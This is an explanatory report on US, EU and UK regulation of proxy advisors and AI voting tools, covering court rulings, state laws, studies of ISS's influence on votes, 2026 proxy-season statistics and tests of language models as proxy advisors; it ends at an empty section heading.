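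The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for ISS on July 1, 2025, in *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc. v. SEC*. Judge Henderson (2025), writing for the court, relied on dictionaries from around 1934, when Congress passed the statute. They defined "solicit" as to plead for something or try to obtain it by asking. The court reasoned that a proxy advisor does neither, because the client asks for the advice. Henderson accepted that advisors greatly influence votes, but found that Congress had chosen to regulate solicitation and not influence.

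Investors can therefore keep buying recommendations that come without the company's reply. The ruling would probably protect an AI vendor too, since its clients also request the advice. It would offer less protection to an activist that gave shareholders a free chatbot designed to win their votes, because Henderson noted that inducing a vote for one's own purposes can still be solicitation.

The SEC can still regulate proxy advisors under the Investment Advisers Act. Registered firms owe their clients fiduciary duties, must keep records and are open to SEC inspection. ISS has registered, and Glass Lewis is reportedly moving toward registration, according to A&O Shearman.

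### Advice to pension plans

In April 2026 the Department of Labor explained when a proxy advisor becomes a fiduciary under ERISA, the federal pension law. Its *Technical Release 2026-01* (2026) interprets existing law, under which an advisor with any control over how a plan's shares are voted is a fiduciary for those votes. The release does not amend the Department's regulation on proxy voting, as the lawyers Lichtenstein, Remmer and Reinstein note in *DOL Guidance Creates New ERISA Risks for Proxy Advisory Arrangements*.

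Giving advice can also make an advisor a fiduciary if it meets all five parts of a 1975 test:

- The advice concerns the value of securities or other property, or whether to buy or sell them.
- The advisor gives it regularly.
- The two sides have a mutual understanding about the advice.
- Under that understanding, the advice will be a primary basis for the plan's investment decisions.
- The advisor tailors it to the plan.

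The Department believes ongoing, tailored voting advice for a fee will ordinarily pass the test, and that a written disclaimer won't necessarily change this. A court might disagree that such advice passes, since a recommendation to vote against a director is not obviously advice on what a share is worth or whether to buy it. The Department regards voting rights as plan assets, but it doesn't explain why advice on how to vote counts as advice on valuing or trading them.

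If the Department is right, plan members could sue an advisor whose recommendations served non-financial goals. The plan's manager would still be responsible for the plan's votes, but would share the blame with the advisor.

The Department's definition of a proxy advisor covers any entity that sells voting advice, regardless of the form of the advice or what the entity calls itself, so an AI vendor can be a fiduciary. A vendor that sets the voting policy and casts the votes clearly controls the votes, while one that licenses software for a manager to set up with the manager's own guideline has a better argument that it only supplies a tool. The AI system itself cannot be a fiduciary, because ERISA's test applies to individuals and entities, and software is neither.

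### The 1987 antitrust letter

On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it said it had "no current intention" of using antitrust law to stop ISS from opening. The Department had relied on ISS's assurance that it would advise on corporate governance and stay out of companies' operations. It now believes that ISS's consulting for companies conflicts with that assurance.

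The Department did not find that ISS had broken the law. But A&O Shearman notes that ISS is now more exposed to government action and to private suits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, has been investigating both advisors since November 2025. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Withdraws 1987 Business Review Letter Issued to ISS* (2026) describes possible consequences for advisors that issue uniform voting advice.

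The Justice Department stated that lawful voting on a proxy advisor's recommendation "does not raise competition concerns". Investors therefore face less risk than the advisors, which might have to change what they sell.

### What Texas and Kansas require

Texas was the first state to act. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2337*, passed in 2025, requires a proxy advisor to attach a warning to any advice that takes account of non-financial factors. The warning must explain that the advice puts other objectives ahead of shareholders' financial interests. The advisor must also send the warning to the company and post a notice on its home page.

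The same duties also apply to purely financial advice if the advisor contradicts the board on a shareholder proposal without a written economic analysis, or opposes a director without stating that it considered only shareholders' financial interest. An advisor that gives clients conflicting advice on the same ballot item must tell those clients, the company and the state's attorney general, and disclose which advice serves only financial interests. The law makes an exception for clients that expressly asked for a non-financial service.

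The rule on conflicting advice would affect much of the advisors' business, because clients with different policies will often get different recommendations on the same proposal. ISS told a court in Kansas that custom policies governed 90 percent of the shares for which it made recommendations in 2024.

The Kansas law, enacted in 2026, applies only to advice against management. The advisor must either provide a written financial analysis or declare that it has none. The analysis has to weigh the short-term and long-term costs and benefits and conclude which vote would most likely raise shareholder value. A copy goes to the company's board. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000.

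### Consumer protection or censorship

Texas defended its law as protection for shareholders who pay for advice in the Attorney General's *Defendant's Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state also argued that the law regulates commercial speech, which would give the state more leeway, and that it resembles other securities disclosure rules. The legislature found that advisors apply long, general policies to thousands of votes without explaining whether those policies raise returns at a particular company.

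The states have a point about the lack of financial evidence. ISS acknowledges that it generally does not estimate how a recommended vote would affect a company's share price, but replies that many ballot items involve questions that nobody can quantify.

The advisors object that the laws punish them for taking one side. Glass Lewis argues in its *First Amended Complaint* against Texas that the state's law violates the First Amendment by burdening views the government dislikes. Both firms also object to having to publish statements about their work that they consider false.

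Glass Lewis gave the Kansas court the example of a pension fund whose custom policy opposes any director who attended fewer than 75 percent of board meetings. The fund has already decided that attendance matters and only wants Glass Lewis to apply the rule. Under the Kansas law, Glass Lewis would have to analyze the financial effect of opposing each absent director and tell the fund whether its policy was a good idea. If it refused, it would have to announce that it had no such analysis, which might suggest it had done no work.

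The advisors have won every preliminary ruling that A&O Shearman reports. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in its *Memorandum and Order* (2026), issued on June 24, that the state's law discriminates by viewpoint because it burdens only advice against management. Such a law must survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and Kansas did not argue that its law could. Judges also blocked enforcement against the two firms in Indiana in June and in Oklahoma on October 31.

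In Texas, Judge Alan Albright blocked enforcement of the law in August 2025, three days before it took effect. ESG News' *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of Anti-ESG Law* reports that he found it unconstitutionally vague and discriminatory, and in conflict with federal pension law. The state dropped its appeal that November, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton*.

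The Labor Department has since disagreed, in general terms, with Albright's view of pension law. It reasons that if a state requires warnings only on non-financial advice, no ERISA plan should receive one, because the plan's advisors aren't allowed to give such advice. This reasoning only partly supports the Texas law, which also requires warnings on some purely financial advice.

None of these rulings is final. Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026) reports that at least thirteen states have proposed or enacted laws on proxy advisors. Legislators could redraft their laws to cover all advice, including advice that favors management. That would address the objection that the laws discriminate by viewpoint, but not the objection that they force advisors to make statements. States can also use their older consumer-protection laws, as Florida did when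 it sued ISS in November 2025 for allegedly misleading clients. For now, the injunctions stop these four states from requiring warnings to clients of ISS and Glass Lewis.

### Whether an AI vendor counts as a proxy advisor

Texas defines a proxy advisor as a person who, for compensation, provides voting advice, research on ballot items, governance ratings or voting policies to shareholders or to those who vote on their behalf. The definition doesn't depend on the technology, so a company that sells an AI system to read proxy statements and recommend votes would qualify. A vendor whose software only analyzes proposals might also qualify, because the definition covers research.

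The definition fits other arrangements less well. A manager that builds its own tool, as JPMorgan did, is probably not a proxy advisor, because it uses the research itself and does not sell voting advice to other investors. The developer of a general-purpose language model is harder to classify. It sells access to a system that will answer almost any question, and the manager turns that system into a voting tool by supplying a guideline and a proxy statement. The Texas law leaves open whether a court should treat the system's answer as paid voting advice or treat the model as an input, like a database.

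Under the Kansas law, a written financial analysis has to describe the experience and location of the "personnel who formed the recommendation". If a language model formed the recommendation, an AI vendor may have nobody to describe, unless an analyst who approved the result counts. A vendor without such an analyst might have to declare that it had no financial analysis, however detailed the model's reasoning was.

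The Texas injunction protects only ISS and Glass Lewis, and it restrains only the attorney general and people acting under him. Greenberg Traurig's *Court Blocks Texas AG's Enforcement of New Proxy Advisor Law* describes the order as persuasive but not binding if another advisor seeks the same protection. The law also lets clients, companies and their shareholders go to court themselves. In principle, a new AI vendor advising on a Texas company is therefore more exposed than ISS and Glass Lewis. It could sue as they did, but a start-up may not be able to afford that, so state laws aimed at the duopoly may discourage its competitors.

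### Brian Daly's case for AI

The SEC's Brian Daly gave the clearest official view of AI voting in his speech of January 8, 2026. He spoke for himself, and the speech does not bind the SEC or protect a manager that follows it.

Daly first questioned whether managers need to vote at all. He noted that a manager and its client can agree that the manager will vote only in limited circumstances, or never. He suggested that index funds consider whether taking positions on corporate matters fits their purpose of matching an index. He thought managers who pick companies on their merits generally should vote on fundamental matters. Any manager that votes must do so on an informed basis and in the client's best interest.

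He then called AI tools "a compelling opportunity". He imagined an AI agent that reads dozens or hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with the manager's stated values and drafts recommendations "pretty much, for free". But he said managers have to train the agents and review their output, and should be able to explain and audit how they use them.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported Daly as saying that AI shouldn't be used to replace human judgment. His own wording was softer. He described AI, "done right", as a tool that "enhances—not replaces—human judgment", which is advice on good practice rather than a ban.

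Daly's two suggestions are in tension. Cost is an accepted reason for not voting, but if AI makes the research nearly free, a manager can't easily claim that a vote isn't worth the expense and would have to argue instead that voting doesn't matter to its strategy. Human review still costs money, so the saving depends on how much review a manager has to do.

Daly did not specify that amount. "Reviewed" could mean that a person reads every recommendation, checks a sample or looks over the results once a year. He was more definite about proxy advisors. He considered their services valuable when they follow specific instructions and the manager reviews them periodically. If the same standard applies to AI, a manager could let software vote on the appointment of auditors and check a sample afterwards. Letting it vote on a contested merger that nobody at the firm has read about would be much harder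 to defend.

The binding requirement is still the SEC's 2003 rule on written voting policies. It doesn't mention AI, so a manager would have to show that relying on the system was reasonable, which is difficult without tests and records. Asaro, Altman and Daniel's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices and Adviser Reliance* advises managers to keep people overseeing the AI, document its use and include it in annual compliance reviews.

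Brutian and Beigi of Glass Lewis argue that because a manager cannot delegate its fiduciary duty, that duty also covers the design of its AI system. Their premise matches the Labor Department's position since 1988. Under current rules, a manager can probably let an AI system produce its votes on routine items, but it remains responsible for bad votes.

Daly also criticized managers whose votes on non-routine matters nearly match a proxy advisor's standard policy. A manager that uses an AI tool with the vendor's default guideline would invite the same criticism. If the tool applies the manager's own guideline, the client should expect the votes to match it closely, and the manager has to show that the guideline suits the client.

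In July 2026 Daly again urged managers to assess their voting practices and talk to SEC staff, who he said were working on policy in this area. Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) records no new position on AI.

### When similar votes might make investors a group

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an investor with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose its stake. Investors who act together count as one owner, called a group. Trump's order requires the SEC to analyze whether managers form a group when they use a proxy advisor to coordinate their votes. Daly said he raised the issue "because the President did", and warned that habitually following one advisor's recommendations could make a manager part of a group.

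Suppose five unrelated managers each hold 3 percent of a company and all follow ISS's house policy. None crosses the reporting threshold alone, but as a group they would hold 15 percent and have to report it. Above 10 percent, other rules can force investors to give up profits from short-term trades in the company's shares and forbid them to sell the shares short. Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting* advises sustainability-focused managers that file the short disclosure form, meant for passive investors, to discuss with lawyers whether their voting might require the longer one.

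Asaro and his colleagues say that treating an advisor's clients as a group would be a "sharp departure" from earlier guidance, in which the SEC looked for concerted action. They don't see how two investors could be acting in concert if neither knows how the other is voting, or even that the other exists. They expect the industry to challenge any such rule.

Neither Trump's order nor Daly's speech applies the idea to investors who share an AI model. If taking advice from a common source were enough to form a group, these investors would be hard to exempt, because ten managers who use one vendor's model with its default guideline are in much the same position as ten clients who follow ISS's house policy. If the law requires some form of agreement, neither set is a group merely because its members' votes match.

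The case against sharing a model is usually weaker than the case against sharing a proxy advisor. ISS publishes its house policy, so a client that follows it can predict how other clients that follow it will vote. Managers who license the same language model may each give it a different guideline and not know who else uses it. The risk would grow if a vendor told its clients how the others planned to vote, or if managers chose a model in order to vote together. Matching votes alone would prove little in either case, because two managers who usually support management will agree on most ballot items even without a common advisor or software.

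### European and British rules

The EU and the UK rely mainly on disclosure. The EU's Shareholder Rights Directive, as amended in 2017, asks asset managers to publish a policy on how they engage with companies. Each year they must report how they voted, explain their most significant votes and disclose their use of proxy advisors. A manager that doesn't comply must publicly explain why.

The directive's definition of a proxy advisor covers firms that professionally analyze company disclosures to inform investors' votes, so it would include many AI vendors. These firms must disclose the main features of their "methodologies and models", their main sources of information and the qualifications of the staff involved. An AI vendor would therefore have to publish an outline of its system. None of the US federal rules discussed above requires this.

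The UK kept similar rules after it left the EU. It also has a voluntary Stewardship Code, run by the Financial Reporting Council. Signatories report on how they vote and how they oversee their service providers. The version in force since January 2026 has separate principles for proxy advisors. Neither the directive nor the code requires a person to approve each vote. A manager could let software decide most ballot items and still comply with both, provided the manager reported accurately on its voting and on the firms that helped.

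## What voting records show

Politicians and regulators have acted against proxy advisors on the assumption that the advisors control large blocks of votes. Economists have tested that assumption with voting records, and the most careful of the tests described below found that advisors have a large effect on votes. Researchers could also use voting records to check whether a manager votes differently after replacing an advisor with AI, but nobody appears to have published that comparison for JPMorgan.

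### Why agreement with ISS can mislead

At companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market, pay plans that ISS supported in 2026 won an average of 94.4 percent of the vote, and plans that ISS opposed won 73.5 percent, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). This 21-point gap overstates ISS's influence if investors object to the same plans as ISS for the same reasons. For example, a plan that rewards a chief executive for a bad year would lose votes even if ISS did not exist. Cooley warns that its figures show correlation, not causation.

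Shareholder proposals pose the same problem. By Cooley's count, environmental proposals averaged 33 percent support when ISS backed them and 14 percent when it didn't. But Westcott notes in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) that the climate proposals ISS backed were generally the milder ones, such as requests to disclose emissions or any plans to cut them. Investors would probably have preferred those anyway.

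High agreement with ISS is also weak evidence that a manager follows its advice, because ISS usually sides with management. In 2026, ISS opposed 12.1 percent of pay plans, according to Westcott, and 11.6 percent of director candidates, according to Cooley. A manager that always backed management, without reading ISS's reports, would have matched ISS on about 88 percent of both. Researchers learn most from the ballot items on which ISS and management disagree.

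### A cut-off that worked like an experiment

In an ideal test, ISS would issue its recommendations at random. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) comes close to this by using a cut-off in the rules ISS applied to say-on-pay votes in 2010 and 2011. ISS first looked at each company's total shareholder return, which combines share price gains and dividends. If the return was below the industry median over both one year and three years, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. Companies just below the cut-off were much like those just above it, but the closer examination made them more likely to receive a negative recommendation.

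Malenko and Shen (2018) later sent the SEC their full paper, which covers 2,020 votes at 1,932 companies. They compared companies on either side of the cut-off:

- Just below it, ISS was about 20 percentage points more likely to oppose the pay plan.
- Average support for the plan was about 5 points lower there.

The cut-off changed ISS's recommendation at only about one company in five, so those companies must account for the whole 5-point drop in average support. Dividing that drop by 0.20 gives a loss of 25 points for each negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen then ran a regression on the 403 votes closest to the cut-off and found a smaller jump in ISS opposition, from 10 to 25 percent, but again an effect of about 25 points.

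The method would fail if investors themselves voted against companies for below-median returns. Malenko and Shen therefore looked at say-on-pay votes in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, and at votes on directors, which the rule did not cover. Support did not fall at the cut-off in either case.

A 25-point loss of support rarely defeats a pay plan. Shareholders rejected 29 of the 256 plans that ISS opposed and none of the 1,764 that it supported. But boards respond to opposition well short of a majority. Malenko and Shen cite research in which more than 70 percent of US companies changed their pay policies after at least 30 percent of votes went against them.

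A simple comparison of the plans ISS supported and opposed also gives a gap of about 25 points. So correlation apparently did not overstate ISS's influence in this sample, though it can. Malenko and Shen suggest this may be because large long-term investors did their own research on each company while ISS applied uniform standards, so the two did not tend to object to the same plans.

The estimate strictly applies only to pay votes in 2010 and 2011 at companies near the cut-off. It also depends on a small difference in support. If that difference had been 3 points instead of 5, the same division would have given an effect of 15 points.

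Other estimates are lower. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts 6 to 10 percent of votes. According to Malenko and Shen, that range assumes that individual investors vote as institutions would if ISS did not exist. This is hard to defend, because individuals differ from institutions in many ways besides their access to ISS. In 2013, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch estimated the effect on pay votes at 5.7 to 25 points, depending on how many investors are assumed to do their own research. Malenko and Shen's method needs neither assumption, which is a good reason to prefer their figure for the votes it covers.

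### Which investors follow the advice

ISS's recommendations influence some investors more than others. Malenko and Shen found a stronger effect at companies whose institutional shareholders were numerous, held small positions or traded often. An investor with a tiny stake gains little from studying a proxy statement, so it has more reason to rely on someone else's analysis.

*Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) used the voting records of individual funds and reported that over 25 percent of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS's recommendations, while others gave them little weight. Funds that had more to gain from research, or could do it at lower cost, relied on ISS less. These funds also earned higher risk-adjusted returns. That doesn't prove that voting research raises returns, since a fund with skilled analysts may both pick better shares and vote more carefully.

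The gap is even wider in contested elections. Mutual funds support an activist's candidates 57.5 percent of the time when ISS recommends them and 17.8 percent when it recommends against them, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Academics Study Mutual Fund Voting Patterns in Proxy Contests* (2018). Some of that 40-point difference must come from the contests themselves, because funds are more likely to back an activist when the company has performed badly, and poor performance probably influences ISS too.

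Mutual funds are only part of the market. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) examines say-on-pay votes by other institutional managers, including hedge funds and private wealth firms. Only 44 percent of these managers vote on pay, but the shares they vote are worth twice as much as those the mutual funds vote. Small managers tend to abstain or side with management, while large ones monitor companies more closely. AI that makes research cheap could therefore lead managers who now abstain to vote, as well as change the votes of those who follow ISS.

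### How far the records reveal default voting

The best evidence of default voting in these studies comes from the funds that relied almost entirely on ISS. This evidence is indirect because voting records don't show whether anyone read a ballot item before the fund voted on it. A fund could study every proposal and still agree with ISS.

Custom policies can hide default voting from researchers who compare a fund's votes only with its proxy advisor's house policy. Using data from a major proxy advisor, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* that 80 percent of funds receive customized advice, which often differs considerably from the advisor's house recommendations. A fund that departs from ISS's house policy may look independent in its public record even though ISS's software applied the fund's custom policy and cast every vote automatically. This is still default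 voting, but it is less troubling than when the advisor chooses the policy, because the fund chose its own rules.

Logs from the voting platforms could settle the matter, but Form N-PX does not require managers to publish them.

### The 2026 season in numbers

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in the 2026 season, down from 951 in 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The share of voted proposals that won a majority fell from 14 percent to about 7 percent. However, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support rose from 24.3 to 27.9 percent in Broadridge's data.

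Other counts differ, mainly because they cover different companies and dates. The table adds figures from Westcott and from *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), written for the Conference Board, a business research group. It also adds Proxy Analytics data summarized in *Shareholder Proposals* (Morrison, 2026). A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

| Source | Coverage in 2026 | Proposals submitted | Average support | Won a majority |
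|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIN Presswire | Season to June | About 789, down from 951 | – | About 7% of those voted on, down from 14% |
| Westcott | All US public companies, January to June | 714, down from 898 | – | 30, down from 55 |
| Marchis-Mouren and Lapore | Russell 3000, January to June | 622, down about 20% | 24% | 30 of 398 voted on |
| Morrison | July 2025 to May 15, 2026 | 722, down about 17% | 25.3%, nearly unchanged | – |
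| Randall, from Broadridge | Meetings from January to June | – | 27.9%, up from 24.3% | – |

The detailed counts roughly agree, all showing a fall in submissions of between 17 and 21 percent. Westcott reports the largest drop, probably because she compares the first half of 2026 with what appears to be the whole of 2025. The Conference Board's 30 wins out of 398 come to 7.5 percent, close to EIN Presswire's figure. EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) also mentions estimates of a 40 to 50 percent fall in submissions, far larger than in any of the detailed counts, but does not name their source.

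Broadridge's figures cover votes for shares that investors hold through brokers and banks, but not shares registered directly with the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments* also notes that Broadridge's overall average can be higher than both the individual and institutional averages. Broadridge's 2026 figure is therefore best compared with its own figure for 2025.

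Average support can rise even when no investor changes how it votes. Suppose 100 governance proposals win 35 percent support each and 100 environmental and social proposals win 10 percent each. If half of the environmental and social proposals disappear the next year, the average rises from 22.5 percent to 26.7 percent. In Broadridge's data, the number of environmental and social proposals that went to a vote fell by 47 percent, so the change in the mix could explain most of the rise in average support.

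The mix of proposals also helps explain why fewer won. By Westcott's count, shareholders filed 102 proposals for an independent board chair in 2026, up from 37 in 2025, and these rarely pass. They filed fewer of the kinds that often pass, such as proposals to put all directors up for election every year. Westcott also counts 24 winning governance proposals in 2025 that the board had not opposed, but only 8 in 2026. Excluding these, wins fell from 31 to 22, a much smaller decline than in the headline figures.

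Sources disagree about whether investor support for governance proposals rose or fell from 2025 to 2026. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that average support fell from 38 to 33 percent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* reports a rise from 26.1 to 31.2 percent. Their figures are close for 2026 and differ mainly for 2025, so the change each reports depends on which 2025 proposals it counts.

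### The SEC staff's withdrawal from exclusion reviews

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders place proposals in a company's proxy statement. The company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as dealing with ordinary business or arriving late. Companies used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff agreed not to recommend enforcement if the company excluded the proposal.

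On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the 2026 season. They cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already available. The exception was proposals that a company considered improper under state law. Companies still had to notify the SEC if they planned to exclude a proposal. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff sent a letter of no objection without reviewing the merits.

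Exclusion requests fell by nearly 50 percent, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, though some observers had feared that companies would exclude far more proposals. A company that excluded a proposal without the staff's agreement ran a greater risk of a lawsuit, and shareholders filed six lawsuits during the season. Companies excluded 22 percent of proposals, down from 24 percent in 2025, by Westcott's count.

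The staff's withdrawal is the main reason it is hard to judge AI voting from the season's totals. It changed which proposals investors could vote on in the same months that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo changed how they voted. Many companies appear to have let proposals go to a vote when they expected little support for them. Such proposals lower both average support and the share of proposals that pass, even if every investor votes as before.

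The 2025 season is also a poor baseline, because the SEC staff issued guidance that February that made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies tried to exclude about 42 percent of proposals that year, compared with 27 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2026. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would avoid some of this distortion. The 2027 season may be no easier to interpret, since Cooley reports that the staff will stop responding to companies that plan to exclude proposals and that the SEC is preparing a proposal to rescind the rule.

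ISS's own recommendations also changed. ISS supported 68 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2021, 10 percent in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026, according to Westcott. A manager with a fixed voting guideline could therefore agree with ISS more or less often from year to year.

### Votes on pay and directors

Exclusion rules don't affect votes on executive pay or directors, because companies put these votes on the ballot themselves. Support in these votes barely changed. Average support for pay plans rose from 90.6 percent in the first half of 2025 to 91.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Westcott. *Proxy Season Early Review* (Morrison, 2026) cites Georgeson data in which average support for directors was about 96 percent by mid-May, compared with about 95 percent in 2025.

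Plans that ISS opposed also did slightly better, winning 74 percent support on average, up from 72.6 percent a year earlier. Westcott may be right that ISS is losing influence as investors rely more on their own analysis of pay, but a change of 1.4 points is weak evidence for this. Strong share prices made investors more generous about pay in general. ISS also began to judge pay against five years of performance instead of three, so it may not have opposed the same kinds of plans.

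Support for management was already rising before JPMorgan introduced Proxy IQ. In *US proxy voting trends*, Morningstar analyzed 6.2 million fund votes and found that average support for management's ballot items rose from 95.0 percent in 2024 to 95.6 percent in 2025.

Market totals could hide a large change in how one manager votes. If a manager casts 2 percent of the votes at a company and switches from opposing a pay plan to supporting it, total support rises by only 2 points. Across thousands of companies, with switches in both directions, the effect on average support would be too small to notice.

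### How to test what changed at JPMorgan

The votes needed for a proper test are now largely public. Form N-PX covers the year to June 30, and Cooley expected institutional investors' 2026 votes to become available in September. JPMorgan's mutual funds must report every vote. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of these filings showing whether JPMorgan's support for management or its agreement with ISS changed. The season's totals don't show this for Wells Fargo either.

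A researcher could compare JPMorgan's votes before and after the switch with those of similar managers that kept their proxy advisors. Each year's comparison should include only ballot items on which both JPMorgan and the other managers voted, so that changes in the mix of proposals affect both sides equally. It should also focus on items where ISS opposed management.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that JPMorgan sided with ISS on 40 percent of those items before the switch and 30 percent afterwards, while the other managers went from 42 to 38 percent. JPMorgan's agreement fell by 10 points and the other managers' by 4, so the estimated effect of the switch would be a 6-point drop.

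JPMorgan had dropped the advisors' recommendations and enlarged its stewardship team by the end of 2025, before it completed the move to Proxy IQ on April 1, 2026. Comparing its votes in 2024 and 2026 would therefore mix the software's effect with those of the other two changes. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 seasons would mostly reflect the loss of outside advice and the extra staff. Comparing the 2025 season with meetings after April 1, 2026 would better measure the effect of Proxy IQ.

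Proxy IQ doesn't cover JPMorgan's foreign votes, so they can also help test whether the tool caused the drop in agreement with ISS. If agreement fell by the same amount abroad, a new guideline or a change in the firm's attitude would be a more likely cause than the tool.

Wells Fargo would be harder to study than JPMorgan. Allspring votes the mutual funds' shares, so the public record of Wells Fargo's wealth division probably consists mostly of say-on-pay votes. ISS opposes only about one in eight say-on-pay proposals, which leaves far fewer informative votes than JPMorgan's funds provide.

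JPMorgan cast thousands of votes, but they all come from one firm that made one decision to switch, and its voting might have changed that year for unrelated reasons. A researcher should therefore calculate the same change for each manager that kept its advisor and see whether JPMorgan's stands out. Because advisors also make recommendations based on clients' custom policies, JPMorgan's agreement with ISS's house policy may never have been a good measure of its reliance on ISS. Researchers could measure reliance better if advisors shared their custom recommendations, as one did with Hu and colleagues.

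Even a clear result for JPMorgan would not apply to small managers. JPMorgan had a large stewardship team and its own guidelines before it adopted AI, and the studies of ISS suggest that investors with such resources relied least on its advice. A small firm that replaces ISS's house policy with a software vendor's default guideline could change far more of its votes.

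## Tests of language models as proxy advisors

Researchers have tested language models as proxy advisors by giving them past ballot items and comparing their answers with the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis and with shareholders' votes. The results depend heavily on whether the model is given a voting guideline to apply or has to come up with a policy itself.

### A model that reads ISS's guidelines

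In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) asked Llama 3.3, a language model Meta released in December 2024, how to vote on 5,185 shareholder proposals. The proposals went to a vote at US companies between February 2009 and the end of 2021. Lee and Souther matched 4,566 of them to guidelines that ISS publishes each year.

Lee and Souther took three texts from each company's proxy statement: the proposal, the sponsor's argument for it and the board's argument against it. The model made one recommendation from these texts alone and another after it was also given the guideline, from which ISS's name had been removed. They prompted it to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm, use only information from before the filing date, and answer "For" or "Against" without explanation. They also switched off the random element in the model's choice of words, so the same prompt always produces the same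 answer.

The researchers chose shareholder proposals because boards nearly always oppose them, so both sides' arguments are available in writing. They also believe that these arguments contain the information ISS's guidelines call for, but one of the prompts they print shows that this isn't always true. In 2012 a shareholder wanted senior executives at Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company, to keep at least 75 percent of the shares they received as pay, after tax, until retirement. ISS decided such proposals case by case, partly on whether the company already had "rigorous" ownership rules, which for a chief executive meant holding shares worth at least ten times base salary.

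Abbott's board wrote that its chief executive had to own 175,000 shares. ISS's test also requires his salary and the share price, but the prompt contains neither, so the model had to guess or rely on what it had learned in training. It matched ISS on 49.6 percent of the 121 proposals of this type.

The test also doesn't require models to find the facts. The three texts and the guideline typically total about 1,000 words, far fewer than a full proxy statement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* describes general-purpose models as inconsistently accurate on long, complex documents. An in-house voting tool would have to find the relevant passages before it could apply a guideline to them.

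### Why 75 percent is a weaker result than it looks

The model matched ISS on 71.7 percent of all the proposals without the guideline, and on 75.0 percent of the 4,566 with one. Lee and Souther conclude that AI "can reasonably act as a proxy advisor" on shareholder proposals if it receives reasonably detailed criteria.

But ISS supported most of these proposals. Always answering "For" would have matched ISS on 74.1 percent of the full set and 80.3 percent of the proposals with a guideline, both higher than the model's rates.

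The model's agreement with ISS rose from 71.7 to 75.0 percent because the higher figure leaves out the 619 proposals that had no matching guideline, so the guideline didn't cause this rise either. ISS opposed 72 percent of those proposals and the model supported 79 percent, and they agreed on only 43 percent. By Lee and Souther's counts, the model matched ISS on 75.6 percent of the other 4,566 proposals before it saw the guideline and 75.0 percent afterwards.

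The guideline did change which proposals the model got right. The table uses Lee and Souther's counts for the 4,566 proposals. Its last column averages the two before it, so a program that gives every proposal the same answer scores 50, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Version of the test | Overall match with ISS (%) | Match where ISS was for (%) | Match where ISS was against (%) | Average of the two (%) |
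|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "For" | 80.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, no guideline | 75.6 | 89.6 | 18.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama, with guideline | 75.0 | 85.3 | 33.3 | 59.3 |
| Same, with organizations' names removed | 76.1 | 87.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 |
| Same, told to use nothing but the guideline | 76.3 | 88.4 | 27.1 | 57.7 |
| Same, told to act as a fund manager | 72.2 | 80.4 | 38.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3, with guideline | 66.3 | 70.4 | 49.6 | 60.0 |

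The guideline raised the score on this measure from 54.2 to 59.3, but the model still approved two-thirds of the proposals that ISS opposed. That tendency would lower its score more today, because ISS now opposes most environmental and social proposals.

Lee and Souther judge Qwen3, a newer and larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be worse at the task than Llama. Qwen3 matched ISS less often overall because it approves fewer proposals, and ISS approved most of those in the sample. But it identified half of the proposals that ISS opposed, and the average of its match rates on supported and opposed proposals is about the same as Llama's.

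The model did better against Glass Lewis. Using that firm's guidelines, it matched 64.4 percent of the firm's recommendations on 2,164 proposals. Always answering "For" would have matched 60.0 percent. This is modest evidence that the model was applying the guidelines to the facts.

The reported agreement rate has also changed between versions of the paper. Lee and Souther reported about 79 percent in *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in August 2025, and about 74 percent in a later summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute. An earlier prompt described the model as working for ISS, which they report produced stronger results in several tests.

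### Where the model and ISS disagreed

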